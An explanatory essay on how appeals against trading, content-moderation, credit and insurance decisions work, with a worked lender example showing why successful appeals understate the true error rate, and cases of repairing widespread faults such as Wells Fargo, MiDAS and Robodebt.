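In trading, the nearest thing to an appeal is a request to cancel a clearly erroneous trade. The exchange decides based only on how far the price was from the market, regardless of who was at fault. MiFID II requires European trading venues to be able to cancel, vary or correct trades in exceptional cases.

US exchanges set numerical thresholds for cancelling trades after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when some stocks briefly traded at a cent. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where the stocks had been shortly before. They chose the 60% figure afterwards, and a sale at 59% below the earlier price stood. Under the later rules, a firm normally has 30 minutes to complain. The threshold for a single stock priced above $50 is 3% in normal hours, but it rises to 30% when an event affects 20 or more stocks. Knight Capital's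 runaway orders affected 154 stocks, so the higher threshold applied, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of them.

The thresholds are wide and the deadlines are short because cancelling a trade harms someone else, whereas no other applicant loses a loan when the lender approves one on appeal. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at €8 from a firm selling by mistake and resells them at €10. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, the trader still owes the second buyer 1,000 shares and has to buy them at the current price.

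Exchanges now rely more on preventing mistaken trades. US markets automatically block trades outside a band around the recent price, and since 2022 they have normally let trades inside the band stand. Nasdaq, which runs the main Nordic exchanges, also let the trades stand after Citigroup's mistaken sale in May 2022.

### What happens to appeals against platforms

According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. At the 2026 rate of 21 million decisions a day, platforms would have made about 15 billion decisions in two years, and users would have appealed roughly 1% of them. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the appeals total and the daily rate may not cover the same platforms or period.

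Outside dispute bodies handle far fewer cases than the platforms do. According to the Commission, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users filed about 40 million appeals with the platforms over the same length of time.

Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that began work in November 2024, published its first results in autumn 2025. It had received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which about 3,300 fell within its remit, and had decided more than 1,500. It overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of those cases. Users chose which cases to bring, so this share is not the error rate for all platform decisions. The centre also ruled for the user by default when a platform did not supply the disputed post. Those default rulings are evidence of poor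 cooperation by platforms, but not of whether the posts broke the rules.

Platforms have to consider an outside ruling in good faith but do not have to follow it. Rulings can also be slow. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 days in very complex cases. That may be acceptable for a closed business account, but it is of little use to someone whose post about an election disappeared the week before the vote. The Act requires platforms to publish the median time they take to decide complaints, so users can at least compare platforms.

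### Credit and hiring have no comparable figures

Lenders and employers do not have to publish how many people challenge their decisions or how many succeed, and neither field has comparable public statistics. The nearest evidence on credit comes from Britain, where the largest banks set up an appeals process in 2011 for small businesses they had refused credit. In its first year, businesses filed 2,177 appeals, and the banks changed their decision in about 40% of them. These figures cover refusals by both software and managers.

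A US study of credit reports offers indirect evidence. The Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 people check their reports and reported in 2013 that one in five had an error that a credit agency corrected after they disputed it. Corrections raised the credit scores of about one in 20 participants by more than 25 points. Unlike most borrowers, the participants had help and a reason to check their reports.

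In American health insurance, people rarely appeal even when their chances are good. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment, according to the research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and won at least in part 82% of the time. Some refusals were probably overturned because a doctor sent in a missing document, not because the insurer had made an error.

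### Why appeals understate error

The example lender refuses 3,000 people in a month. Of these, 150 (5%) appeal, and reviewers reverse 30 (20%) of the appealed refusals. If the lender counted only these 30 reversals, it would report that 1% of its refusals were wrongful, half its limit of 2%.

The lender then has an experienced officer re-examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. The officer finds that 1.5% of the sample were wrongful. If that rate holds across all 2,850 unappealed refusals, about 43 more were wrongful.

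| | Refusals | Wrongful | Share wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Not appealed, estimated from the audit | 2,850 | 43 | 1.5% |
| All | 3,000 | 73 | 2.4% |

The lender is over its limit. In general, if *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of those that reviewers reverse and *q* the share of the rest that an audit finds wrongful, the true rate is

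*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *q* = 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.015 = 2.4%

The opposite mistake is to assume that all refusals are wrong as often as the appealed ones. That would give an estimate of 600 wrongful refusals, eight times the true number, because people with a good case are much more likely to appeal.

A lender that measured its error rate by successful appeals alone would also look more accurate if it made appealing harder. If it hid the appeal link and half as many people appealed, with the same success rate, reviewers would reverse 15 refusals and the reported error rate would fall to 0.5%. The true rate would stay at 2.4%, and 58 people instead of 43 would be left with a wrongful refusal.

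The lender expected its system to propose about 70 wrongful refusals a month and its officers to catch at least ten of them before the letters were sent, leaving no more than about 60. The total of 73 is higher, so either the officers are catching very few or the system has become worse.

The audit gives only an estimate. If the officer read 600 files and found nine wrongful refusals, the true number among the 2,850 could plausibly be from about 20 to 80. That puts the monthly total between 50 and 110, a range that includes the limit of 60. Five months of similar results would narrow the monthly range to between about 61 and 87, but the lender should not wait that long to investigate, because its best estimate is already above the limit. Reading 600 files at 25 a day takes 24 working days, slightly more than a month's work for one officer.

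An appeal can succeed even when the original decision was correct. For example, a lender may correctly refuse a loan to a man who then wins his appeal with a job contract he signed after applying. Reviewers should record such reversals separately from errors, or the lender will overstate its error rate.

### Repair for people who never appealed

An appeal repairs only one case, so if the cause was a shared fault, the lender has to find everyone else the fault affected. Suppose the payslip fault ran for 20 working days before the lender noticed it.

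The lender uses its logs to find when the faulty import software went live and when engineers replaced it. It searches that period for every application with the affected kind of payslip and finds 1,000. It rereads the original documents, corrects the incomes and reruns all 1,000 applications with the model version and cut-off in force at the time. The system had originally refused 640 of them but refuses 300 with the correct data, so 340 refusals were wrongful.

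The lender should then write to the 340 applicants and offer each of them the loan without a new application, after checking that their circumstances have not become much worse. It should also compensate those who have already lost money. At the average of 200 per wrongful refusal assumed earlier, compensation would total 68,000. A flat payment would be unfair to the few who lost far more, perhaps because they could not reach a job without a car, so the letter should invite them to claim the difference. If the lender passed the false incomes to a credit agency or anyone else, the GDPR generally requires it to send them the correction too.

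More people receive money when the lender contacts them and pays without waiting for a claim. A 2019 Federal Trade Commission study of refunds from US class actions found that, in the median case requiring a claim, only 9% of those notified filed one. At that rate, only about 31 of the 340 would receive anything if they had to file a claim.

If a lender's model underrates self-employed people, rerunning it will repeat the error, so the lender has to rescore the refused applications with a corrected model or have officers read them. Faults are harder to trace when the lender didn't keep the records that would show the cause. A lender that kept only the final income figure, and not the payslip, would have to ask every applicant to send their payslip again.

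Such a repair went wrong at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, where a calculation error in its software led it to deny mortgage changes to struggling borrowers who qualified for them. The bank corrected the error in October 2015 but did not disclose it until August 2018, when it said it had wrongly denied about 625 people, about 400 of whom had lost their homes. A wider search three months later raised the figures to about 870 people wrongly denied and about 545 who had lost their homes. Compensation can only partly make up for the loss of a home.

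Michigan had to reopen tens of thousands of cases from 2013 to 2015, when its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud and charge them heavy penalties. When the agency re-examined about 22,000 accusations that the software had made without human involvement, it found no fraud in 93% of them. Many of the accused had never appealed, in some cases because the notice went to an online account they no longer used.

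Successful appeals can also fail to change a bad system if the organisation treats each one as an exception. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member repeatedly rejected the income averaging used in Robodebt. The government accepted those decisions without appealing to a court, so no binding ruling followed, and it kept raising debts the same way for more than two years.

To prevent this, an organisation can decide in advance how many individual reversals must lead to a wider search. The lender might start one after three reversals in a month for the same cause. After the Colombian cartoon case, the Oversight Board similarly recommended that Meta reassess any banned image if users often won appeals against its removal.

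### Cost, gaming and the persistent

Appeals can be worth the expense that companies object to, even when the lender loses money on them. Suppose each of the lender's 150 monthly appeals costs 50 to review, or 7,500 in total. That is 250 for each of the 30 refusals reversed. If those 30 applicants have an average default risk of 5%, the lender expects to earn 150 on each loan, so it loses 100 on each successful appeal. But each applicant avoids a loss of 200, so the lender and applicant together gain 350 before the review cost of 250. A lender that considered only its own profit would not offer appeals, which is a reason for the law to require them. The calculation assumes that the appeal is quick enough to spare the applicant the loss.

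The cost may be much harder to justify for a platform, since Appeals Centre Europe set its fee for platforms at €95 a case, far more than most posts earn. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) criticised Colorado's draft rules on behalf of business. But for the decisions that the state's Act covers, it still named meaningful human review among the high-impact duties that should come first if the state phased them in.

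People can also abuse appeals. A refused applicant can send a forged payslip, and a spammer can contest every removal. Under Colorado's August draft, if a lender got a figure from someone else and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word is enough to show it is wrong. That would protect people from errors they cannot disprove, but also let a dishonest applicant dispute a genuine debt. Lenders can reduce this risk by keeping supporting documents and verifying new ones with an employer or bank.

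AI makes it much easier to file appeals in bulk. Landau and colleagues list "out-of-control" contestability, such as bots flooding an agency with comments, as a research topic. If an app appealed for all 3,000 people the example lender refuses, the lender would receive 150 appeals a day instead of seven or eight and need about 20 reviewers instead of one. The lender could start with appeals that identify a specific factual error. The Digital Services Act lets platforms, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones. A lender should be slower to block anyone, since most people who are refused a loan appeal only once.

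The objection that appeals favour the persistent is harder to answer. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes often cannot pay a lawyer or take time off work, and that free legal services have little capacity. Suppose the lender's 73 wrongful refusals fall almost equally on two groups, about 36 in each. If 60% of the wrongly refused people in the first group appeal and win, but only 20% in the second do, the lender corrects about 22 refusals in the first group and seven in the second. The appeals process has then made an almost even spread of errors unequal.

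Simpler forms, other languages and telephone help would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The lender can do more by using the audit to look for the causes of errors and reopening every affected case itself, which reaches people whether or not they complain. It should also compare appeal rates between groups. If one group rarely appeals but the audit finds just as many errors among its refusals, the lender can direct more of its own checks to that group.
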